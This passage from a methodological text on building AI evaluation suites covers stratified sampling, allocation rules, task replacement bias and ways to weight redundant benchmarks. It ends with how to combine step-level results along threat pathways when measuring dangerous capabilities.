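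Equal allocation estimates the total less precisely but compares domains more precisely. The standard error of the gap between the science and software scores is 8.1 points with equal allocation, 11.2 with proportional and 12.1 with Neyman. This advantage would be greater in a catalogue with many small domains, because proportional allocation would give a domain with a weight of 1% only two of the 200 tasks, too few for a separate score. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes the same choice between one estimate for the target mixture and separate guarantees for each stratum, which readers can reweight later. Square-root allocation is a good compromise for a suite that reports both a total and a profile, because it adds only 0.2 points to the standard error of the total.

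Reweighting the convenience sample gives the least precise total because each legal task has to count 35 times as much as each software task. The effective sample size summarizes the loss:

n<sub>eff</sub> = 1 / Σ (W<sub>h</sub>² / n<sub>h</sub>).

It equals 200 for proportional allocation and about 63 for the convenience sample, so builders who used the convenience sample would lose more than two thirds of the value of their tasks. The formula assumes results vary equally in every domain, but most of the convenience sample's tasks are in software, where this model's results vary least, so the true equivalent for this model is about 60.

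A more cautious margin of error also depends on the effective sample size. The usual margin of about two standard errors relies on an approximation that can fail for small samples. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), an audit of whether models do better on benchmark questions as published than on rewritten versions, therefore also reports a margin that holds for any sample size. For scores between 0 and 1, this 95% margin is √(ln 40 / (2n<sub>eff</sub>)). That is 9.6 points for the proportional suite, compared with the usual 6.6, and 17 points for the convenience sample, compared with 12.

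### Strata based on predicted success

Dividing the catalogue by domain improves precision only slightly. A random draw with the same weights but no strata would have a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 3.4, because most of the variation is between tasks within a domain. Kumar and Raj explain that if a system succeeded on every task in some strata and failed every task in the others, one task from each stratum would be enough to find its exact score. Builders should therefore try to group tasks on which the system is about equally likely to succeed. Suppose the 40% success rate in law is an average of 70% on one half of the tasks and 10% on the other. Splitting the domain into these halves would cut the standard error of the law score from 6.9 to 5.5 points with the same 50 tasks.

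Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested this idea on image classifiers. They wanted to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a large set of images when people could label only a small part of it, such as 100 images. Their method has five steps:

1. Predict how likely the classifier is to be right about each image, based on its own confidence or on a stronger model.
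2. Group images with similar predictions into ten strata.
3. Draw images at random from each stratum.
4. Have people label them.
5. Estimate the accuracy with the Horvitz–Thompson formula.

With proportional allocation, stratified sampling was never less precise than simple random sampling. The gain ranged from nothing on one dataset to about fivefold on a set of car photographs and tenfold on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. (A tenfold gain means that the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true accuracy, falls to a tenth.) Neyman allocation sometimes did better still, but sometimes did worse than simple random sampling, because Fogliato and colleagues had to estimate each stratum's variability from the classifier's predictions. On one dataset the classifier was overconfident, so the rule gave too few labels to a stratum where the classifier looked almost certain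 to be right but often wasn't.

Gains have been smaller in work on language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues had a cheaper model answer each question ten times, then sorted the questions into five strata by how much the answers differed in meaning. On four benchmarks, their method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than simple random sampling to reach the same precision. They also compared allocation rules on a corrected version of MMLU. The table shows each rule's mean squared error relative to simple random sampling, averaged over five label budgets.

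| Allocation | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Square-root | 86.3% |
| Neyman, with variability predicted by the cheaper model | 83.7% |
| Neyman, with the true variability | 82.8% |

Nobody could use the last rule in practice, because it requires the answers the evaluator is trying to avoid collecting. At a budget of 100 labels, the predicted version appeared to beat it, with a relative error of 80.7% against 85.7%, so differences of a few points between the rules are probably noise. A relative error of 83.7% corresponds to a reduction of only about 9% in the standard error.

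The largest comparison supports the simplest rule, which is to sample each stratum in proportion to its size. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used three datasets of human preferences and the answers of 19 question-answering systems. They divided each group of responses into ten strata by an automatic judge's scores, then revealed the human verdicts for a quarter of the responses. In the preference datasets, sampling without strata gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than proportional sampling with them. With the strata, also using the judge's scores to correct the estimate could reduce the error by at most another 1% to 5%.

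Unequal allocation, which gave more labels to the strata where the judge seemed uncertain, was risky. Across the 19 systems, its effect on the error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top stratum were good, so the allocation rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5. People accepted only 77% of those answers, so the stratum needed many labels. The rule worked best for a system whose five lowest strata had no variation, because labels used there were wasted.

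Evaluators can also estimate variability from a small pilot, but the estimate can be far too low. If the model succeeds on half of all management tasks and evaluators try two, the results will match half of the time. The estimated variability would then be zero, and a simple Neyman rule would stop sampling the domain with half the weight. When Morikawa and colleagues tested such rules with small pilots on a dataset of online comments, the error could rise more than tenfold. Their own method adds tasks one at a time, each to the stratum where it appears to reduce the variance most. An extra task in a stratum reduces the variance by W<sub>h</sub>²S<sub>h</sub>²/(n<sub>h</sub>(n<sub>h</sub> + 1)). To estimate this reduction, the method draws a random plausible value for S<sub>h</sub>, which varies widely while the stratum has few results. The method's error stayed within about 8% of the best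 possible and was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation.

These experiments all start from a large pool of finished questions or answers, where the main cost is labelling. Builders who start from a catalogue have to predict success from a one-sentence entry, which is much harder, so their gains will probably be smaller. Roughly dividing each domain into easy and hard entries is still worthwhile, because wrong predictions don't bias the estimate under proportional allocation.

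### What reweighting can't repair

The Horvitz–Thompson formula requires every entry to have some chance of selection, because an entry that can't be selected has no result to weight. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) describes two ways that part of a population can end up with no chance. With undercoverage, the list leaves out part of the population, as a web survey leaves out households without internet. With cut-off sampling, researchers deliberately exclude everything above or below a threshold. Suites have both problems. A catalogue of occupations leaves out unpaid activity, and builders often exclude tasks that take longer than a few hours.

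Suppose the four-domain suite has no legal tasks. An evaluator could divide law's 25% weight among the other domains in proportion to their weights, which would give a total of 57.3%. That total is correct only if the model does as well in law as it does on average elsewhere, but its success rate in law is only 40%. Without assuming anything about law, the evaluator knows only that the other domains contribute 43 points and law contributes between 0 and 25. The total is therefore between 43% and 68%, and no choice of weights can narrow that range.

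The problem is harder to notice when a domain has tasks, but only easy ones. Suppose the model succeeds on 60% of easy legal tasks and 20% of hard ones, and each kind makes up half of legal work. A suite with only easy legal tasks would give a law score of 60% and a total score of 58%. Law would still have its full 25% weight, and every measure of balance between domains would be perfect.

Properties other than difficulty can also cause this. METR sorts its software tasks by how long they take people, but tasks of equal length can differ in how easy they are to check. The essay *benchmarking real work*, posted on the forum LessWrong, calls a task "fuzzy" if its goal is unclear or if it is hard to tell whether someone has achieved it. Repairing a program until it passes a set of tests is clean work, while deciding which parts of the program to redesign is fuzzy. The essay argues that long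 software projects involve a lot of fuzzy work, but that benchmarks include few fuzzy tasks because they are hard to mark. Models also tend to do better when they can check their own progress, partly because tasks with checkable results are convenient for training. A benchmark with too many clean tasks would therefore overstate what models can do.

METR's own results suggest that length alone doesn't determine difficulty, so it matters which two-hour tasks builders choose. According to figures quoted in *the length of horizons*, another LessWrong essay, agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in this shortfall. Progress over time was similar on more and less messy tasks. The evidence is limited because METR's collection contains no very messy tasks, which are the ones the argument is about.

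Suppose half of all two-hour work is fuzzy, and a model succeeds on 70% of the clean tasks and 40% of the fuzzy ones, for a true average of 55%. A suite of 50 two-hour tasks with only 5 fuzzy ones would give 67%. Builders who have labelled the tasks as clean or fuzzy can get an unbiased estimate by giving each group half the weight, but it would be only as precise as an estimate from 18 evenly weighted tasks. If the suite has no fuzzy tasks, reweighting can't correct the estimate. It is much better to include fuzziness in the strata before drawing the tasks.

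### Entries that resist becoming tasks

A random draw selects sentences from a catalogue, and builders then have to turn them into tasks, which is very difficult for some entries. Settling a dispute between employees, for example, depends on people's reactions over several weeks, and experienced managers may disagree about whether the result was good. A builder with a deadline will be tempted to replace the entry with another management duty that has a correct answer, such as preparing a budget in a spreadsheet. Such replacements can bias the sample. Similarly, if pollsters try the neighbours when nobody answers the door, they survey the right number of people but too many who are usually at home.

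Suppose builders draw 100 management entries and can't make tasks from 40 of them. The model would succeed on 60% of the buildable entries and 35% of the others, so its true success rate on management is 50%. If the builders replace the 40 with buildable entries, the management score becomes 60% and the total rises from 53% to 58%. That 5-point error is larger than the standard error of 3.4 points, and drawing more tasks would not remove it.

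Builders can also make an entry easier without replacing it. They might turn drafting a complex commercial lease into multiple-choice questions about leases, and the records would still show a task for that entry. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, that tests of knowledge work still largely follow the logic of traditional language-processing tests, so a higher score doesn't reliably mean that a system is better at the work.

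Readers can detect these changes only if builders keep more than the finished tasks. The useful records are:

- the complete list of entries in the order of the draw, including those that never became tasks
- the reason for each failure and the hours that builders spent on it
- every replacement, with the entry it replaced
- the percentage of entries in each stratum that became tasks
- difficulty ratings of the entries, which experts make before anyone tries to build a task
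- ratings of the finished tasks on the same scale, by experts who did not build them.

If 95% of software entries but only 60% of management entries became tasks, the management score is less trustworthy. The early difficulty ratings show whether the missing entries were harder than the others, and the later ratings show whether builders simplified entries while turning them into tasks. Readers need the list of failed entries to tell a suite with 40 replacements from one with none.

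Some replacements are unavoidable. Builders can limit the resulting bias by drawing a reserve list for each stratum in advance and taking replacements in order, so that they can't pick convenient ones. They should still count the original entries as missing, because the replacements are all buildable and so can't represent entries that weren't.

A better solution is to follow up a random sample of the failures. The builders in the example could pick 10 of the 40 missing entries at random and pay experts to build tasks for them and mark the answers by hand. Each of the 10 would count as four entries. The bias would disappear if all 10 attempts succeeded. The standard error of the total would rise to 4.3 points because the suite would have fewer management tasks and their weights would be uneven. That is still lower than the typical error with replacements, which is about 6 points including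 the bias.

The essay on fuzzy tasks proposes a less laborious way to collect hard-to-mark tasks. Before starting a piece of work, engineers would save the state of the project and a rough statement of their aim. Afterwards, an AI system would turn these records into full instructions and marking criteria for the engineers to check. Someone who has just done the work can probably judge an agent's attempt in less than 5% of the time the task took to make. At 5%, marking 20 attempts would take about as long as the original work. According to the essay, some work, such as writing strategy documents or exploratory research, would remain too hard to mark this way. The tasks would also come from whatever the engineers happened to be doing, so builders would still need to match them to entries from the draw.

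If some entries still have no tasks, evaluators can show how much the total depends on them. Similarly, Opoku and Banahene can't measure how far the comparison questions in their audit differ from the benchmark, so they report the result for a range of assumed differences. In the management example, the missing entries carry 20% of the total weight. The total would be 58% if the model did as well on them as on the rest, 53% if it did 25 points worse, and 46% if it failed them all. Readers can then decide which assumption is plausible.

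### Steering a task generator

When a language model writes the tasks, there may be no list to draw from. Builders can still control the mix by asking for more tasks where they have too few. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for a collection of 32,112 tasks that train agents to use computers. They classified tasks by platform, domain (ten groups based on O\*NET), difficulty, setting, and whether the task involves one application or several. These five properties have 720 possible combinations. The sampler counts the tasks in each combination and is more likely to choose combinations with fewer tasks next. This is called inverse-frequency sampling.

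In the simplest version, the chance of drawing the next task from a domain is proportional to one divided by the number of tasks already in that domain. With the convenience pool of 140 software, 30 management, 20 science and 10 legal tasks, the next task would have a 53% chance of being from law, 26% from science, 18% from management and 4% from software. This rule pushes the counts towards equality, so it suits a suite with equal weights. If the domains have different importance weights, builders can divide each domain's weight by its number of tasks instead. Law would then have a chance of 50%, management 33%, science 15% and software 1%. Builders who start with a large surplus in one domain should also drop some of its tasks, because 140 software tasks would make up 10% of a suite only if it had 1,400 tasks in total.

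CUA-Gym combines this rule with fixed limits and repeated passes. The first pass spreads tasks across each application's features, the next fills the gaps, and the last adds unusual cases. No domain may have more than 21% of the tasks, at least 40% must be hard, and at least 35% must involve several applications. The finished collection meets these limits, with 45% hard tasks and 38% that involve several applications. The paper also states a minimum of 1,000 tasks per application, but 32,112 tasks seem too few to meet it for 110 applications.

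Steering controls how many tasks each combination has but not which tasks the model writes for it. A model asked for hard management tasks may write 50 variations on scheduling. Generated tasks have no known inclusion probabilities, so a standard error calculated from them applies only to the tasks that model tends to write. Builders can avoid part of the problem by drawing catalogue entries at random and having the model write a task for each one.

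The final checks can also undo some of the balance. Wang, Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the tasks several times. They removed the tasks it never solved, judging them probably impossible, and thinned out those it solved immediately. These and other checks at this stage removed 1,278 tasks. The filter makes sense for training, because an agent learns little from tasks it always fails or always solves. In an evaluation suite, it would remove tasks that were merely too hard for one model, which are the ones most likely to distinguish stronger models later. Evaluation builders should instead have a person check each unsolved task and keep it if it is possible.

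## How are near-identical tasks kept from counting many times?

Builders who merge published benchmarks can introduce as much repetition as a task generator does, often without noticing. If a suite averages six benchmarks equally, each has a weight of 17%. If one is added again under a different name, it counts twice as much as each of the others and makes up 29% of the total, although nobody decided that it was more important.

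Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but it is harder to spot benchmarks with different names and subjects that rank models in almost the same order.

### Counting independent signals

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, look for this kind of redundancy in models' results. They start from a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, where every cell records a pass or a fail. They subtract each task's average pass rate, so that only differences between models remain. Then they use singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits the table into independent patterns. If σ<sub>i</sub>² is the amount of variation that pattern i explains, the effective dimensionality is

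ED = (Σ σ<sub>i</sub>²)² / Σ σ<sub>i</sub>⁴.

It is 1 when a single pattern explains all the differences between models, and k when k patterns explain equal amounts.

Suppose four models, A to D, attempt two tasks. A and B pass the first task, while C and D fail it. If the second task has the same results, it adds nothing to the comparison, so ED is 1. If A and C pass the second task while B and D fail it, ED is 2. For two tasks with equally variable results and a correlation of r, the formula simplifies to 2 / (1 + r²). A correlation of 0.5 gives an ED of 1.6, and a correlation of 0.96 gives 1.04.

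Sha and Zhao applied the same formula to the six benchmark scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, Hugging Face's ranking of open models. Across 4,576 models, ED was 1.7 out of a possible 6. Scores on the reasoning test BBH had a correlation of 0.96 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30.

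The six benchmarks could have an ED of 1.7 without four of them being copies. The ED would also be 1.7 if their scores were equally variable and every pair had a correlation of 0.71. Correlations of that size can arise just because some models are better than others at nearly everything.

### Labels are a poor guide

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether models use software tools correctly. Sha and Zhao grouped its 20 categories by how similarly 109 models ranked on them, and found only seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, for example, fell into one group. Across 1,000 individual tasks, ED was 1.5.

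MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from biology to economics, and the average correlation between them is 0.95. ED is 1.1 for the subject averages but 6.8 for the individual questions, so models' relative performance varies across questions but hardly across subjects.

BigCodeBench has only one label, practical programming, but an ED of 29. Sha and Zhao found that 100 of its tasks that use the same software library had an ED of about 18, compared with 19 for 100 tasks from seven libraries. When they chose the 100 tasks with the most similar results, ED fell to about 10. Spreading tasks over many topics may therefore add little variety in how the tasks separate models.

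Redundancy between benchmarks seems common. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that the typical benchmark has another that predicts its scores almost perfectly. The closest pair, with a correlation of 0.997, is two versions of a test for made-up facts, one about concepts and the other about objects.

### What correlations can't establish

ED is an upper bound on the number of independent abilities behind the results. Pass/fail results measure ability only crudely, so correlations between tasks look weaker than they are and ED is too high. Sha and Zhao compared BigCodeBench's results with randomly shuffled ones and found only about eight patterns stronger than chance would produce, far fewer than 29.

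ED also depends on which models took the test. With 10 models instead of 153, BigCodeBench's ED falls from 29 to 7. The choice of models can even change the sign of a correlation. Scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a reasoning test, have a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard but −0.64 in a selection of 188 that overrepresents well-known models. Evaluators should therefore use many models similar to those they want to compare. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* warns that almost any two benchmarks will correlate when only a few leading models have taken both, because the strongest model tends to come first on each.

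A high correlation also doesn't show that two tasks need the same ability. Current models that score higher on biology questions also score higher on economics questions, but the correlation would weaken if a developer trained a model on economics alone. Someone who had dropped the economics questions as redundant would miss the change.

Correlations also ignore how high the scores are. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on one benchmark and 20, 30 and 40 on another. The correlation is perfect, so either benchmark alone can rank the models. But dropping the harder one would raise every model's average by 15 points, which matters if the suite is meant to estimate how much of the work a model can do.

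The effect of redundancy on rankings varies. Removing MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard reversed the order of fewer than 3% of model pairs, but the leader dropped to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a suite of 22 Portuguese-language tasks for models that turn text into numbers, contains several tasks built from the same texts. Dropping the repeats reversed the order of about 1.5% of pairs among 93 models, and seven of the top ten stayed in the top ten.

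Sha and Zhao recommend flagging any pair of benchmarks with a correlation above 0.9, adding variety if a suite's ED is below 2, and checking that a new benchmark's correlation with every existing one is below 0.7. (*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses the same limit of 0.7 to pick tasks within benchmarks.) These thresholds are useful for deciding what to examine more closely, but they are poor rules for deletion because, applied strictly, they would remove most of MMLU-Pro's subjects. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which examines 12 benchmarks, notes that a highly redundant benchmark may still be valuable because it represents an ability that many of the benchmarks measure. It is usually better to keep similar tasks and split the weight among them.

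### Families of tasks

The simplest way to share weight is to group tasks by origin. METR divides its software tasks into families of 1 to 20 tasks each. One family, for example, consists of crossword puzzles of different sizes to construct. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain that a model's results within a family tend to be similar, so they give each task a weight of

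1 / √(number of tasks in its family).

In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family has a weight of 4. A task with no relatives has a weight of 1. The family therefore counts four times as much as the single task. It would count 16 times as much if every task had equal weight, and the same as the single task if every family had equal weight.

Whether four is the right number depends on the correlation ρ between results within the family. A family of n tasks is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tasks. For 16 tasks, a correlation of 0.2 gives 4. A correlation of 0.6 gives 1.6, so the square-root rule would give the family too much weight. Builders with enough results can estimate the correlation, but the square root is a reasonable default for those who don't have enough.

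The rule makes little difference to METR's own conclusions. In a March 2026 note, METR reports that removing it changes the estimated time horizons by less than 10%.

Sharing weight also helps in the earlier example of two similar programming tests and an unrelated legal test. If each programming test gets a quarter of the weight and the legal test gets half, the legal test's share of the variation in the total rises from 22% to 53%.

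### Weights based on similarity

Families require a yes-or-no decision about each task, but similarity is a matter of degree. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, ask what a good weighting rule should do when builders can only measure how far apart two tasks are. They propose five requirements:

- Positivity: every task has some weight.
- Symmetry: tasks in equivalent positions have equal weights.
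- Clone fairness: near-identical tasks have nearly equal weights.
- Continuity: a slight change to the tasks changes the weights only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy of a task affects only the weights of tasks close to it.

Deleting one benchmark from every pair with a correlation above 0.9 fails two of these tests. The deleted benchmark gets no weight, and a change in correlation from 0.89 to 0.91 takes a benchmark from full weight to none. METR's rule fails the locality test, because adding another crossword task would increase the crossword family's total weight and so reduce every other family's share.

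Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that symmetry and clone fairness conflict with another property one might want, that a group's total weight stays the same however many near-copies it contains. For example, a suite might have one isolated task and a tight cluster of three. If the three are equally far apart, each should have a sixth of the weight. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the third should have a quarter and the other two an eighth each. But the three can be arbitrarily close together in both cases, so near-identical tasks would have very different weights.

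Their own solution can be pictured as a map on which each task is the centre of a circle, with all circles the same size. Each task gets the area that only its circle covers, plus an equal share of any area where its circle overlaps others. Its weight is its fraction of the total area covered.

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extend the approach to any measure of distance. They choose a threshold, link every pair of tasks closer together than the threshold, and group tasks that have the same links. Each group gets an equal share of the weight, split equally among its members. They repeat this for a range of thresholds and average the weights. Suppose two programming tasks are 0.1 apart, a legal task is 1 away from both, and the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 0.5. Below 0.1, the three tasks are separate and each gets a third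 of the weight. Above 0.1, which is 80% of the range, the programming tasks get a quarter each and the legal task gets half. The average weights are about 27% for each programming task and 47% for the legal task.

Both papers leave builders to choose the measure of distance. Equal weights also rest on the assumption that all tasks are equally distant from each other. This is rarely true of a pool of published benchmarks.

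### Balance of Benchmarks

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use a simpler formula, inverse-density weighting, and test it on real scores. A language model converts the text description of each benchmark into a list of numbers, and the distance d<sub>ij</sub> is the angle between the lists for benchmarks i and j. The similarity of the two benchmarks and the density around benchmark i are

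k(d<sub>ij</sub>) = e^(−d<sub>ij</sub>² / 2h²) and ρ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> k(d<sub>ij</sub>).

The sum includes the benchmark itself, with a similarity of 1. The benchmark's weight is 1/ρ<sub>i</sub>, divided by the sum of 1/ρ over all benchmarks so that the weights add up to 1. The constant h determines how close two descriptions must be to count as similar, and Lin and Lin set it to a quarter of the median distance. A benchmark with no neighbours has a density of 1. If someone lists it twice, each entry has a density of 2, so the two entries together have the same weight as the original.

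The table compares the rules for an invented suite of 16 closely related programming tasks and one legal task.

| Rule | Share of the 16 programming tasks | Share of the legal task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per task | 94% | 6% |
| Square root of family size | 80% | 20% |
| Inverse density, similarity of 0.5 | 65% | 35% |
| Inverse density, similarity of 0.9 | 52% | 48% |
| Equal weight per family | 50% | 50% |

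Lin and Lin collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. The scores cover only about 10% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, because developers report different benchmarks. To rank the models while accounting for differences in benchmark difficulty, they fit a curve for each benchmark that links its scores to a common scale of ability.

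They then added four exact copies of one benchmark, ranked the models again, and repeated this for eight benchmarks. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with inverse-density weights, though one model still moved by 44 places with the latter. When the copies had reworded descriptions, the average rose to 0.96. A plain average of standardized scores, without the fitted curves, moved models by 5.9 places, so the curves improved stability about as much as the weights did.

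Exact copies are the easiest case, since a builder could delete them. A more realistic test added other organisations' separate measurements of thirteen benchmarks already on the list. The thirteen benchmarks' share of the weight rose from 34% to 44% with equal weights, but to 36% with a version of inverse-density weighting that uses only the benchmarks each model reports.

The weights did not clearly improve predictions. Lin and Lin withheld groups of related benchmarks, ranked the models on the rest, and compared that ranking with the results on the withheld ones. In the larger of their two comparisons, the average correlation was 0.802 with inverse-density weights and 0.799 with equal weights, a difference that could easily be chance. One general ability probably dominates most of these scores, so moderate changes in the weights hardly affect the models' ranking. Using all the available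 benchmarks instead of a selection of ten raised the correlation by about 0.035 with both kinds of weights, which is another reason to keep similar benchmarks.

Inverse-density weights can do worse than equal weights when scores are missing. When only a quarter of the models that reported the original benchmark also reported the copies, inverse-density weights moved models by 0.76 places, compared with 0.68 for equal weights. With four copies on the list, each of the five entries gets a fifth of the benchmark's intended weight, so the benchmark counts for only a fifth of what it should when a model reports the original alone. Such gaps are common. Lin and Lin matched each benchmark with the one whose description was most similar, and typically only 36% of the models that reported one also reported the other.

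The solution is to calculate density separately for each model, using only the benchmarks its developer reports. If the developer reports only the original, the original gets full weight. This reduced the average movement to 0.15 places, which makes this version the better choice for combining scores from developers' announcements.

Task descriptions reveal only some kinds of redundancy. On a separate set of results, Lin and Lin found no clear link between how similar two tasks' descriptions were and how similarly models did on them after allowing for general ability. The rule also affects only very close neighbours, and treats the 148 benchmarks as equivalent to 104 separate ones. A pool with 60 differently worded programming benchmarks would therefore still be mostly programming.

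### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed an older method, Nash averaging, which sets task weights from the models' results through a game. One player chooses a mix of models to maximize the score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimize it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Each model's rating is its average score, weighted by the task player's mix.

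Suppose model X succeeds on 90% of attempts at a programming task and 40% at a legal task, while model Y succeeds on 60% and 70%. At equilibrium, Nash averaging gives each task half the weight, and both models score 65%. Adding nine copies of the programming task would put X ahead by 85% to 61% in a plain average. Under Nash averaging, the ten programming tasks split the original task's half of the weight, at 5% each, and the models remain tied.

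Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied with the best AI agents, although AI had appeared to be ahead in published averages. The researchers concluded that the collection had too many games that suited the AI agents. The tie is weak evidence, because all agents in the model player's mix must have the same score at equilibrium.

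The task weights can also change completely when the results change. If X improved to 80% on the legal task, the task player would put all the weight on that task and none on programming. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user and that a small change in the data can change the weights sharply. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available.

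### When common work looks redundant

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* also objects more generally that a method that ignores copies of a task leaves no way to show that the task is important. Similar tasks may be numerous because the work they test is common, and a rule that reduces their weight can then undo the importance weighting.

Suppose builders draw 50 management tasks in proportion to the time that managers spend on each kind of work, and 30 of them involve scheduling. This draw already has the right mix, so reducing the weight of the scheduling tasks distorts it. The model from the four-domain example succeeds on 70% of the scheduling tasks and 20% of the others, which gives its usual 50% for management. If the 30 scheduling tasks together count as much as one of the others, the management score falls to 22% and the total falls from 53% to 39%. Under METR's milder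 rule, management would score 31% and the total would be 43%.

Berriaud and colleagues note that their requirements deal only with redundancy, not with quality or relevance. Builders must therefore find out why tasks are similar. If each similar task came from a separate random draw, the number of them is an estimate of how common the work is, and they should keep their full weight. If they came from merged benchmarks, a dataset that several builders reused, or a generator that repeated itself, their number reflects only how easy they were to obtain, so they should share weight. If the catalogue lists one duty twice, builders should merge the entries before the draw.

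### Using both kinds of weight

The two aims are compatible if tasks share weight only within their stratum. Let W<sub>h</sub> be the importance weight of stratum h, and u<sub>i</sub> the weight that a redundancy rule gives to task i, such as 1/√(family size) or 1/ρ<sub>i</sub>, calculated from the tasks in that stratum alone. The final weight is

w<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>h</sub> × u<sub>i</sub> / Σ u<sub>j</sub>,

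where the sum runs over the tasks in the stratum. Extra copies then take weight only from other tasks in the same stratum.

Suppose builders assemble the four-domain suite from seven benchmarks. Three are near-identical programming tests on which the model scores 95%. It scores 75% on a fourth, different programming test. Management, science and law have one benchmark each, on which it scores 50%, 60% and 40%.

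| Weights | Software | Management | Science | Law | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per benchmark | 57% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 72.9% |
| Redundancy only | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 64.0% |
| Importance only | 10% | 50% | 15% | 25% | 53.0% |
| Both | 10% | 50% | 15% | 25% | 52.5% |

Redundancy weights alone correct less than half of the error, because they don't reflect the importance of management. With importance weights in place, sharing weight among the three programming tests changes the total by only half a point, but it lowers the software score from 90% to 85%. Builders who publish a profile therefore have more reason to share weight within domains than those who publish only a total.

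The strata have to be narrow enough that common work keeps its share of the weight. Suppose management has half the total weight and its task pool comes from merged benchmarks, but time-use data show that managers spend 60% of their time on scheduling. Scheduling should then be its own stratum with 60% of management's weight, or 30% of the total, and near-identical scheduling tasks can share that 30%. A task that fits two strata, such as summarizing a contract for a lawyer or for a manager, can keep a weight in each because both kinds of work include it.

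Extra tasks in a stratum are still useful if they provide new measurements. Lin and Lin simulated a suite of eight abilities, each with an eighth of the weight and one test. Adding four independent tests of one ability reduced the mean squared error of the total by 10%, because it removed four fifths of the error in one of the eight scores. Adding four exact copies of the existing test instead left the error unchanged.

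Standard errors should also account for the families, because a formula that treats 16 crossword tasks as independent will make the result look more precise than it is. METR estimates its margins of error by repeatedly drawing random sets of families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and recalculating the result each time. Builders can do the same within each stratum, provided it has several families. If all the tasks in a stratum belong to one family, the results don't show how the model would do on other work of that kind.

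## How does sampling change for dangerous capabilities?

The weighting methods described so far are all used to compute an average over many tasks, which barely changes when a system gains a rare but dangerous ability. A random draw would also probably miss the tasks that test for such abilities, such as helping someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a weapon. If one request in 10,000 concerned such work, a random draw of 200 requests would have a 98% chance of including none. Builders could deliberately draw more of these requests, but the Horvitz–Thompson formula would then reduce their combined weight back to 0.01% of the total.

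Counting correct answers can mislead even when every question is about a dangerous subject. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, note that a model could fail 75% of the questions and still be dangerous if its other answers together explained one important part of an attack. They also imagine two models that take 100 questions in ten groups. One correctly answers four questions in each group, while the other correctly answers every question in five groups and none in the rest. The second model has the higher total, 50 against 40, but the danger depends on what the groups represent. The second model would have mastered five routes to harm if each group were a separate route, but it would be stuck on half the steps if the groups were steps of a single attack.

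Evaluators therefore use a catalogue of threat pathways instead. A threat pathway is the series of steps from someone's decision to cause harm to the harm itself. Each step is a stratum from which evaluators draw tasks, and they have to combine the results in a way that reflects how the steps depend on each other.

### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a pathway has four independent steps, and a model succeeds on them 95%, 95%, 95% and 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 74%, but its chance of completing the whole pathway is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 9%. A model that succeeded 74% of the time on every step would have the same average but a 30% chance of completing the pathway.

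*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this product to estimate the probability that a cyberattack succeeds. Each factor is the probability of completing a step given that all the earlier ones succeeded, so the product is correct even if the steps are not independent. Testing each step from a clean start measures a different probability, because in a real attack the third step begins with whatever the model produced in the second, including any mistakes.

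Some parts of a pathway offer a choice of methods, and an attacker needs only one of them to work. If two independent methods succeed with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>).

If two alternative steps succeed independently 30% and 50% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, but their average success rate is 40%. An average therefore understates success when the steps are alternatives, and it overstates success when every step is necessary.

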